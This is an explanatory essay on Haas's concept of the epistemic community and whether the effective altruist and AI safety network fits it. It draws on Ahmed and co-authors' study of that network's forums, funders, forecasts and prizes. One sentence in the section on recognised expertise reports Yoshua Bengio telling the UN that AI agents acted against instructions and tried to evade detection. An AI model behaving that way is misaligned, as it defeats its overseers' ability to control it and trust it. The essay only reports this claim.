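# "Epistemic community" as a name for the effective altruist and AI safety expert network

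## What Peter Haas meant by an epistemic community

In international relations, an epistemic community is a network of recognised experts whom governments consult when they do not understand a problem well enough to know what they want. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors applied the term, in the journal *First Monday*, to people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. These people share funders, forums and ways of reasoning, and they offer governments advice about a technology whose future effects nobody can measure.

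Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and was a large early source of money and people for work on AI risk. Longtermism is the view, held by many in the movement, that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, especially catastrophe. AI ethics is the work of researchers and advocates who focus on the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and surveillance.

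### The definition and its four elements

Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, gave the definition that most scholars still use. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. The members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They have four things in common. Haas mentions followers of the economist John Maynard Keynes as a possible epistemic community within the economics profession, and this group can illustrate all four.

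- Principled beliefs are shared values that give members a reason to act. A Keynesian might hold that governments ought to spare people mass unemployment.
- Causal beliefs are shared views about what produces a problem and which policies would change it. Keynesians trace slumps to a shortage of spending and expect public budgets to make up the gap.
- Notions of validity are the members' own criteria for weighing knowledge in their field. Among economists these might include the fit between a model's forecast and the national accounts.
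- A common policy enterprise is a set of practices that members direct at a set of problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain. British and American Keynesians had theirs in the negotiations over the postwar monetary order at Bretton Woods.

For Peter Haas, an epistemic community defines its own criteria of validity. His father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, had written of epistemic communities that believe in reality tests from outside the group. Peter Haas doubted that such universal tests were available, so he accepted internal ones. He conceded that outsiders may see that a community has standards of proof without being able to apply them.

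Haas's concept draws on older ideas in the sociology of knowledge, including Ludwik Fleck's "thought collective", a group with a common style of thinking, and Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigm. Haas meant something more concrete, a fairly small number of people whom a researcher can name. Later writers have often used the term more loosely. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works that cite Haas's article, across 54 disciplines, and found that few of their authors identify a community by its four shared elements. More often they use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts that gives policy advice.

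### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas explained the influence of experts by a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. As the modern state grew, governments took on technical tasks in health, finance and the environment that their leaders could not master alone. Between about 1950 and 1975, the number of independent countries rose from 70 to 140, and the total number of ministries rose from 850 to 2,500.

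Uncertainty here means that officials lack either adequate information about their situation or the general knowledge to predict what each option would do. Often they can list the possible outcomes but cannot estimate their probabilities. They do not always recognize their uncertainty, and may seek help only after a crisis or a failed policy. A crisis also makes power politics less influential than usual, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which course of action will keep them in office.

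The experts then interpret the problem. They explain how some physical or social process works, how it bears on other issues, and what is likely to follow from acting or waiting, rather than supplying guesses or raw data. Officials may use this explanation to work out where their country's interests lie, and sometimes they discover interests they did not know they had. Experts also narrow the options by explaining why some cannot work, though officials still make the choice. A minister may instead want experts to endorse a decision already made, or to share the blame if it goes wrong. Haas thought that even experts called in for such reasons could end up moving policy towards goals the politicians had not intended.

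Institutionalisation makes an epistemic community's influence last. Members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and their view of the problem becomes the working assumption of the office. Governments that have accepted the view press it on other governments. Adler and Haas (1992) concluded in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, the closing article of the special issue, that the influence of such experts persists mainly through the institutions they help to create.

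### Two cases: the ozone layer and nuclear arms control

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) applies this sequence to the ozone layer, using more than thirty-five interviews and files from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the US State Department. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are industrial gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans. The independent scientist James Lovelock had detected them in the stratosphere and assumed that they were inert. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed instead that chlorine from CFCs sets off reactions that destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. This causal belief turned the known presence of CFCs into a problem for governments.

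Officials were in no position to check the modellers' projections of ozone levels a hundred years ahead. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes occur in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 of them or fewer. Small differences in the assumptions also changed the results substantially. The projected effects on public health were 90 percent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year than if they grew by 1.2 percent.

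The United States banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, according to a timeline from Duke University, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 created the first legal framework for protecting the global atmosphere. That year, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey and two colleagues published evidence of large ozone losses over Antarctica, the kind of shock that leads officials to consult experts.

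UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members Haas identified, includes Rowland, Molina and the meteorologist Paul Crutzen. It also includes Mostafa Tolba, the microbiologist who ran UNEP, Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Richard Benedick of the State Department. The presence of these officials makes institutionalisation easy to see, but it makes influence harder to prove, because an official who already belongs to the community doesn't need to be persuaded.

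Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-depleting substances, in September 1987. In Haas's account, the community mattered most through its effect on the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because their change of position altered the conditions under which everyone else had to decide. DuPont moved against its own product in 1988, and 93 countries agreed to a ban in 1990. UCLouvain counted 198 parties to the protocol by January 2024. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025) also credits the protocol with delaying climate tipping points, since many of the substances it phased out are strong greenhouse gases.

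*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) puts more weight on industry than Haas does. Falkner argues that companies became central because ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution more than many environmental problems do. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Haas also treats DuPont as pivotal. Haas also reports that atmospheric scientists employed by industry kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. The remaining dispute is over how much of the outcome is explained by the science and how much by companies' control of substitute technology.

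The experts on nuclear arms control had far less to measure, because there had been no nuclear war to study. Leaders' expectations of one depended on abstract models and causal theories. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the practice of arms control to a group of American specialists. The American government chose the group's ideas as its basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union. The ideas also spread there, and the two governments built them into the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. The case shows that a community can begin within one country and still shape an international agreement. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that nobody could test the theory, but policymakers treated it as proven and so made it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

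The theorists lost control of what they had started. The 1972 agreements fitted Thomas Schelling's vision of arms control well, but in 1985 he complained that the effort had gone wrong, according to James Cameron, a scholar of war studies. Adler's article has also found readers in the movement that Ahmed and her co-authors write about. One contributor shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum and thought the arms control experts were similar in many ways to the EA community.

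### Telling an epistemic community from other groups

Plenty of groups try to influence policy, and some of them employ scientists. Haas sorted them by what their members have in common.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
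| Discipline or profession | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | No | No |

Several of these groups took part in the politics of whaling. Cetologists, who study whales, formed the epistemic community, while managers of the whaling industry had money at stake and environmentalists lobbied for a cause. Professions differ from epistemic communities in their values. Economists as a whole share methods and a literature without agreeing on what policy is for, while a school within economics may also agree on the purpose of policy. Members of an epistemic community also tend to choose work that fits their principles, which professionals in general seldom do. Bureaucracies operate largely to protect their missions and budgets. An expert who takes a government post may use its leverage, but to pursue ends the expert already had.

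Epistemic communities differ most sharply from interest groups in how they respond to evidence against their beliefs. Haas wrote that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they encountered anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would continue. Dunlop reads causal beliefs and notions of validity as the two elements on which Haas would not compromise. On this reading, members should withhold their advice if they cannot resolve a serious challenge by their own standards. Ordinary disagreement does not count against them, since Haas expected intense internal debate whenever new information arrived.

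Haas's account of what holds a community together gives a reason to expect some members to fail this test, a difficulty he does not resolve. A few pages after proposing the test, he writes that informal networks and institutional ties give members moral support for beliefs that are sometimes marginal in the wider society. He says the same ties strengthen members' commitments and inhibit them from recanting later. A group could therefore have all four elements and still find it painful to change its mind. The test is also awkward to run, because a researcher has to wait for evidence that undermines the central belief, and the members are the ones who judge whether it does.

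In Haas's method, the researcher first identifies the community's members, such as people whose names recur on delegation lists or who draft background reports and brief diplomats. The researcher then learns what they believe from their early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews. If the members use formal models, the researcher can check whether the main variables and equations agree. The researcher also follows the members' activities, looks for their influence on decision-makers at different times, and asks which plausible outcomes that influence ruled out and what else might explain the decisions.

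To show that a community had influence, Haas also wanted researchers to compare the same policymakers before, during and after the community was active, and to compare countries and organisations where its experts were active with those where they were not. Otherwise, researchers might credit advisers with persuading a government that had simply picked people who already agreed with it.

### Limits, criticisms and revisions

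Haas thought that experts have limited influence over states. How far states follow them depends strongly on the distribution of power between countries, and domestic politics also limits their influence. John Ikenberry's study of the postwar economic settlement, in the same special issue, found that agreement among experts mattered only in areas removed from political turmoil. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, the outcome tends to depend on politics. Better knowledge also does not always lead to cooperation. Experts on international commodity agreements concluded that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

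Members of an epistemic community can be wrong. Haas studied their political influence, not whether their advice was correct, and he used "knowledge" to mean accepted belief, which can be false. Rival communities can also give opposite advice. Dunlop cites Jeremy Youde's work on South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" offered a fundamentally different understanding of AIDS from that of the established experts and proposed radically different policies. She also notes that Haas did not claim that epistemic communities were morally superior to other political actors. The term is therefore neither praise nor criticism, although Haas acknowledged that many writers worry that handing decisions to specialists reduces the public's access to power.

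Cross reviewed the concept twenty years later and collected the main objections. David Toke and Ronald Krebs thought that scholars had exaggerated the influence of experts and taken their access to officials for granted. Toke added that governments may know more than outside experts about how to handle a crisis. Krebs suspected that members might be serving their careers or their own country's strategic interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argued that experts who want results have to build coalitions and bargain like everyone else, which weakens the idea that they persuade through knowledge alone. Dunlop also complained that Haas never made clear which of the four elements matters most.

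Cross drew on the studies that followed Haas to list conditions under which experts are more likely to persuade. It helps if the issue is new, complex or politically salient, or if officials are unhappy with past policy. Experts need access to all the top decision-makers whose consent is necessary, and must anticipate what other players will want. They do better when they shape the terms of the first debate than when they try to sway the final decision, and better on technical matters than on broad political beliefs. They benefit from high professional status, respected quantitative data, and rivals who are divided or unsure of their aims. It also helps if the problem is in nature instead of in society, and if the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.

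The ozone scientists had many of these advantages. The arms control theorists succeeded even though they were dealing with how governments would behave in a kind of war that had never happened, so the list is best read as a set of tendencies.

In her own revision of the concept, Cross argues that epistemic communities can be strong or weak and that more cohesive ones should have more influence, a hypothesis she wants comparative research to test. She would measure cohesion by selection and training, the frequency and quality of meetings, shared professional norms and common culture. She also treats uncertainty as the normal state of international affairs, so experts can have influence between crises and long after one has passed. She adds that epistemic communities need not be outsiders, since a committee set up by a government may develop its own aims and loyalties.

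Her last revision broadens what counts as expertise. Diplomats, judges, generals and clergy can form epistemic communities, in her view, because professionalism holds such groups together and society gives them their authority. Cross still thinks a whole discipline will rarely qualify, because its members don't usually agree on policy. A gathering of "Free Tibet" activists probably would not qualify either, because moral conviction motivates them more than professional expertise does, but the human rights lawyers who advise them might.

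## What Ahmed and her co-authors found in the AI safety network

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics in the United States and China, wrote *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. The five were colleagues at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. *First Monday*, an open-access online journal, published the article on 14 April 2024.

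Ahmed and her co-authors wanted to know which social, intellectual and organisational practices built the "AI safety epistemic community" and keep it going. They argue that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one coherent community, whose recruitment and research support each other. Their evidence comes from four "sites": web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. They describe this community in detail and leave the AI ethics community largely aside.

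### Epistemic community and epistemic culture

Ahmed and her co-authors define an epistemic community as "a community with clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production", citing Hendrik Schopmans (2022). This definition is much shorter than Haas's. Shared values match his principled beliefs, and shared methods come close to his notions of validity. The definition leaves out causal beliefs, recognised expertise and the common policy enterprise, so even a school of literary critics that never advises a government could meet it.

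Sociologists used the term "epistemic community" before Peter Haas did. Meyer and Molyneux-Hodgson, in *The Dynamics of Epistemic Communities*, trace one version to Burkart Holzner and his co-authors in the 1960s and 1970s. Holzner used it for working communities that put standards of knowledge before other interests and trusted scientific methods to produce truth. Demortain (2017) notes that Ernst and Peter Haas both drew on this work. Ahmed's definition is closer to Holzner's than to Peter Haas's because it does not involve policymakers.

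The article's stated framework is epistemic culture, a related idea from the sociology of science. An epistemic culture is the practices a group of researchers uses to produce and certify knowledge. Knorr Cetina (1999), in *Epistemic Cultures*, compared laboratories in high energy physics and molecular biology, two sciences whose researchers organise their work and check their results differently. On this view, a group that organised and checked its work differently would have arrived at different knowledge.

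Haas began with a policy problem and asked whether experts had changed the outcome, whereas a researcher studying epistemic culture can ignore governments and examine what a group accepts as evidence and how newcomers learn to tell good work from bad. Ahmed and her co-authors mostly study such practices, although they add that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to the community for solutions. Their introduction mentions neither Haas nor Knorr Cetina.

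An earlier preprint was titled *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*. The published title uses "epistemic culture" instead, which suits a study of practices better. It also adds "field-building", deliberate work to enlarge a research field through grants, courses, fellowships and career advice. The argument seems to have changed little. Princeton CITP announced a talk by Ahmed while the research was in progress, and the talk's summary is almost word for word the abstract that *First Monday* later printed.

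### The FTX Future Fund

A sudden influx of money prompted the study. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through a grant-making body, the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Justin Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that she had been meeting people with these ideas at AI events since her doctorate at Berkeley. They were close-knit and well placed but not mainstream, and she thought the new money could boost them.

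The researchers also used the fund's grants to start looking for people who do AI safety work. Some of the grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off from teaching to do research. Ahmed said these professors thought of the money as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Starting from a funder's grants biases the search toward people that funder chose, who are probably more alike than AI safety researchers in general.

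FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund dissolved. Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors why the study would still matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. They decided it would show how people come to accept beliefs, and build careers on them, during a wave of enthusiasm for AI. The community grew instead. Its survival after losing a major funder is only moderate evidence for the claim that it can maintain itself, because other funders remained and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy.

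### Forums and career advice

The article opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates about AI on web forums. The student never applies to join a movement, but later takes a job building large language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

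Ahmed described how this works in practice in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. Recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, though some had studied philosophy. They read blogs and a small canon of books, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Fellowships and boot camps then introduced them to people already in the field, and some went on to well-paid jobs at AI companies.

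The team looked early on at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with EA roots. It ranks problems by how important and tractable they are and how few people work on them. Anyone who accepts this method has a reason to enter a neglected field, and 80,000 Hours used to present AI safety as one. Ahmed thinks the field has received so much money that it is no longer neglected. 80,000 Hours has nevertheless increased its focus on AI. Koehler, writing for the organisation on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that it now treats helping people work on "making AGI go well" as its best proxy for doing good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

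Some readers of the forum dislike the jobs this advice leads to. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a post about the organisation's YouTube channel, followed a link from a video to the job listings and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commenter objected that much of the safety work at such companies has helped them ship products and made their models more capable.

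People can join the network without sharing its beliefs. Ahmed often met people in EA-branded clothing who told her they did not agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Most of those she interviewed seemed earnest to her, but not all of them called themselves effective altruists or believed in longtermism. This is a problem for a definition that depends on shared values, because some members may share only the forums, the reading list and the funders. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, also describes a field more divided than outsiders might expect. The interviewer asked people to reason from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others, which probably brought out more of their differences.

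### Research papers

Ahmed told Overthink that people also post research on the forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because they feel the matter is urgent. A claim can therefore become a premise of later work before anyone outside the community has checked it. She complained that the community defines AI safety so loosely that it is hard to point to measurable signs of a safer system. She saw value in limited technical fixes, such as a watermark that identifies text written by ChatGPT, but wondered why such ordinary work had to come with a story about securing utopia.

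*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes a similar criticism. It describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and in doing so left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. One reader agreed, and added that researchers who speak mainly to one another have not learned to explain their work to outsiders.

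The evidence from published papers is more mixed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers published between 2020 and 2025. Machine learning and language processing conferences and journals published 97.1 percent of the safety papers. Three topics made up 72 percent of the safety papers: interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), and alignment training (methods meant to make a model act as people intend). Of the safety papers, 93.8 percent relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5 percent of the ethics papers.

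Peer review is therefore common in technical safety research, but the peer-reviewed papers in the same count contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk. A reviewer who approves a method for inspecting a model's internals has not judged whether AI could end humanity. The argument that it could has had to gain acceptance elsewhere, and the books and forums that Ahmed describes are likely places. The count is a limited test of her claims because it covers work in formal venues and cannot show how much research stays on the forums. Many of the papers' authors may also have no connection to effective altruism.

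In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, but nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance. This suggests that alignment researchers admit uncertainty more readily than they arrange for others to test their work. However, Navaie coded this small pilot sample alone, and the confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification runs from zero to 27.8 percent.

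### Forecasts and prizes

Forecasters claim authority from their record of correct predictions, which anyone can check once the outcomes are known. On Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events, 18 forecasters estimated how many more prizes the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest would award for ideas on getting an AI system to report what it actually knows. Metaculus' *How many additional Eliciting Latent Knowledge prizes will be awarded?* records a median forecast of about 11 and a 5.5 percent probability of more than 20, but the contest went on to award more than 20.

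After a miss like this, people can adjust how much they trust the forecasters. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in the same way, and a forecast of AGI may take years to resolve. Accuracy on short-term questions is some evidence of good judgement on long-term ones, but the two kinds differ so much that the inference is uncertain. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up, which would be 2027 at the earliest.

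Forecasts also affect what people do before anyone can check their accuracy. Someone who expects AGI within five years has a reason to change careers now. The notes to Ahmed's episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe describe a community propped up by a spiral of urgency that the community itself reproduces. The habit of putting numbers on catastrophe has also spread beyond the community's forums. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of the AI forums he hosted for the Senate, asked each participant for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI will bring about a catastrophe.

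In 2022 the Future Fund's Nick Beckstead offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* explained that work could also win if it was informative to a panel of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, whom the company Good Judgment would select. Entrants had three months. Such a prize can draw in people who have never worked in the field, and winning one gives an argument standing without the backing of a journal or university.

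The contest only partly fits the description of an insular community. Beckstead's first stated reason for it was to expose the fund's assumptions, and the superforecasters offered a judgement from outside the fund. But the fund chose the questions and decided what would count as an answer. After FTX's bankruptcy, Beckstead warned entrants that the fund would probably never pay the prizes and suggested they send their work to a similar contest run by Open Philanthropy, another large funder with EA ties.

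### Money, disclosure and influence on policy

Ahmed argued in the Overthink interview that AI safety would not have reached public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from the philanthropies that support it. She described a network with its own non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations, which supply arguments and survey results to journalists and policymakers. Some of the money has gone through older institutions, including a pool of about $20 million at the US National Science Foundation. She didn't think this distorted those institutions, because other interests have long used them in the same way.

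When Ahmed presented the research at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether the community had disclosure rules like those for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had instead seen forum posts in which people suggested omitting or playing down a connection to effective altruism. She also recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes a public version of effective altruism, concerned with causes such as animal welfare, from a core concerned with more contested ideas about AI. Ahmed is unsure how many recruits know of any such distinction when they join.

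Ahmed and her co-authors write that members have spread through the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, which ensures that they will keep taking part in debates about AI. These jobs give people access to decision-makers, but showing that they changed a decision would require the before-and-after comparisons Haas asked for. The release of ChatGPT makes such comparisons difficult because the shock could have worried officials without any help from effective altruists. Ahmed told Overthink that the release had alarmed previously sceptical people at the edges of these communities.

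The language of legislation offers some indirect evidence of the community's influence. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The Blueprint treats discrimination and other harms from ordinary use as safety problems, while the bill concentrated on mass casualties and severe financial damage. Wang uses the article by Ahmed and her co-authors to explain where the bill's meaning of safety came from. The match between the community's ideas and the bill shows that the ideas were available to its drafters, but not how much they mattered. Frazier, in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), was cautious about the community's effect on policy, although he saw signs of its political relevance in a Senate roadmap with a section on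 safeguarding against AI risks.

Ahmed thinks the network's effect on policy is negative. She told Hendrix that a "manufactured urgency" was leading policymakers towards rules that might change nothing, while they put off problems with testable solutions. Her main example was the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons. She said instructions have been on the internet since it began, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials. This is a claim about how dangerous AI is, which research on forums and funders cannot settle. The ozone scientists were also a close network that pressed governments to act on projections, and they were right about CFCs.

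Still, how far an outsider should trust a group's claims depends partly on how the group checks them, so Ahmed and her co-authors have good reason to call understanding the community's epistemic culture crucial to evaluating its claims. If a community rewards agreement and seldom invites outside tests, agreement among its members is weaker evidence than it appears. Ahmed doesn't reject everything the community produces. She quoted with approval a friend who thinks things could get very strange very soon and doesn't want to discard all of the community's work.

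### Peer review and reception

The article appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. In their *Introduction for the special issue* (2024), they argue that the wealth, power and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Burrell had asked colleagues for papers about power that they had been unable to publish. A conference had rejected one of her own.

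The editors then had the contributors review one another's papers. Metcalf told Hendrix that they wanted a "supportive peer review process" and had asked the authors about earlier reviews. Many reviewers had apparently advised them not to name power, or had found the papers too negative or too general about the people they described. Metcalf thought these responses reflected pressure within computing to limit criticism of the field, since the papers rested on historical and sociological evidence.

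That may well be true of some of the earlier reviews. The remedy has a risk that Ahmed identifies on the AI safety forums, where people with similar commitments judge one another's work. A reviewer who shares the author's outlook can improve the argument and the use of sources, but is less likely to question the author's starting assumptions. "Too general" is also a serious objection to a paper that describes many overlapping groups as one coherent community, and an AI safety researcher would have been well placed to press it.

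The people the article describes have said little about it. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum central to the AI safety network, the post drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and could not identify its main point. The poster replied that someone else had written the paper, and the other comment was about formatting.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on what the term should cover, cites the article.

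## Does the network meet Haas's criteria?

Researchers in and around AI safety applied Haas's concept to AI, approvingly, several years before Ahmed and her co-authors did. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) argued from the history of nuclear weapons that organised epistemic communities can catalyse arms control, and that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them. He was less hopeful about promises of "meaningful human control", because he thought many military AI systems would remain prone to accidents.

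Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treated AI researchers themselves as an epistemic community. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was describing a community he belonged to. His examples include an open letter on autonomous weapons signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, and a protest by 3,000 Google employees against Project Maven, a US military contract that Google then declined to renew.

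Belfield sorted Cross's conditions for persuasion into five groups and found that all five favoured AI researchers. The issue was new, respected data was available, and the researchers had access to leaders in companies and governments, had joined the debate early, and were more cohesive than their opponents. He expected the novelty to fade and the issue to become more political, so the "window of influence may be shrinking", though he thought it unlikely to close. He also thought growth could weaken the community, because newcomers would not have spent years at the same small conferences.

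Belfield's "AI community" is much broader than the network Ahmed describes. It includes anyone who works on AI or campaigns about its effects. His list of new research groups includes OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but also the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which are both concerned with present harms. His favourable verdict therefore does not carry over to the AI safety network alone. The respected data he had in mind were measurements of bias and mistakes in existing systems, which are mostly the subject of AI ethics. He noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons would not have such data until armies used the weapons. People who warn of human extinction have a more severe version of the same problem.

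### Recognised expertise

Some of the people who warn about advanced AI have as much scientific standing as anyone in the field. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The Korea Times reports that Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, his non-profit for building safe AI (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In October, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in asking for an international regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

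The network also has people inside government. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. Haas had this kind of appointment in mind when he wrote about institutionalisation.

Whether Bengio belongs to the network is less clear. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that he long minimised colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, and changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. He had earned his reputation in machine learning well before he took up AI safety. The network easily meets the criterion if he and Hinton are members, but it would have a weaker claim if it included only people who came through the forums and fellowships. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite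 recently most academics considered such researchers "very fringe".

That reputation has improved. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. But many researchers still publish outside the usual channels. According to Krueger, they say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are busy. This affected how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected the 3,550 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For AI ethics they could download the proceedings of two conferences, but AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they searched the output of 35 laboratories and other organisations, and of individual researchers.

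Members have a reasonable defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Still, in a survey described in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, 17 prominent safety experts named insularity as one of the community's main mistakes, along with overly theoretical argument.

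Transformer is itself close to the network, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Haas would not disqualify experts for having a common funder or being friends. He asks whether policymakers recognise their expertise, and by 2026 several governments did. Academic recognition is more uneven, and a Turing Award is better evidence of understanding neural networks than of being able to foresee how societies will use them.

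### Shared values and causal beliefs

The phrase "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" summarizes the network's central causal beliefs. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that his team at the funder investigated these hypotheses. Many members also explain why companies will not solve the problem unaided. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. Bengio describes the same competition.

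This diagnosis is too widely shared to distinguish a community. Bengio writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches to the Security Council that were very similar to his own. Haas's causal beliefs also cover remedies, and Bengio disagrees with the companies about those. According to Bengio, each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI first because only it would use the technology morally. He rejects this and thinks no company or country is ready to build such systems safely.

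Members also disagree about research. Mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of how a model computes its answers, is one of the field's largest programmes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided". He attributes its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them.

Members also haven't settled what their field is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus on what makes a topic part of it. They expect that many safety researchers would accept a broad definition that includes any work to reduce harm from AI. But in practice those researchers often treat bias and privacy as marginal and catastrophe as central. This is some evidence of a shared outlook, although members may not describe it that way.

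The values are harder to use as a test. Almost everyone would like to prevent human extinction, so sharing that aim is weak evidence of membership. Longtermism is more distinctive, but Ahmed met people in the network who did not hold it, and Bengio attributes his change of course to concern for his children and grandchildren.

### Notions of validity and the dispute over "epistemics"

Rationalists (a community centred on LessWrong and devoted to better reasoning) and effective altruists use "epistemics" as slang for the quality of someone's thinking. The word does not come from Haas. He requires only that members share standards, so a group could agree on poor standards and still qualify.

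Defenders of EA's epistemics think its forecasting culture makes it more careful than most advocacy groups. Critics within the movement complain that its members often put invented numbers into a simple model and present the frightening result as a forecast. Their usual example is *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI that 80,000 Hours turned into a dramatised video for a mass audience. Supporters of such models reply that a bad model is better than none and that readers ignore the caveats. The critics think numbers give a bad model an impression of rigour, which can make it worse than having no model.

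The scenario's title also implies more precision than its forecasters claimed. At one stage, its two main forecasters each gave 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence that were more than a century apart. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, moved its dates later and then, in November 2026, sharply earlier. Good forecasters should revise their forecasts in public, but large revisions in both directions suggest that a single year deserves little weight.

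Some effective altruists cite the truth of longtermism as proof that the movement reasons well. Critics object that longtermism is a value commitment. In Haas's terms, effective altruists who argue this way confuse a principled belief with a notion of validity.

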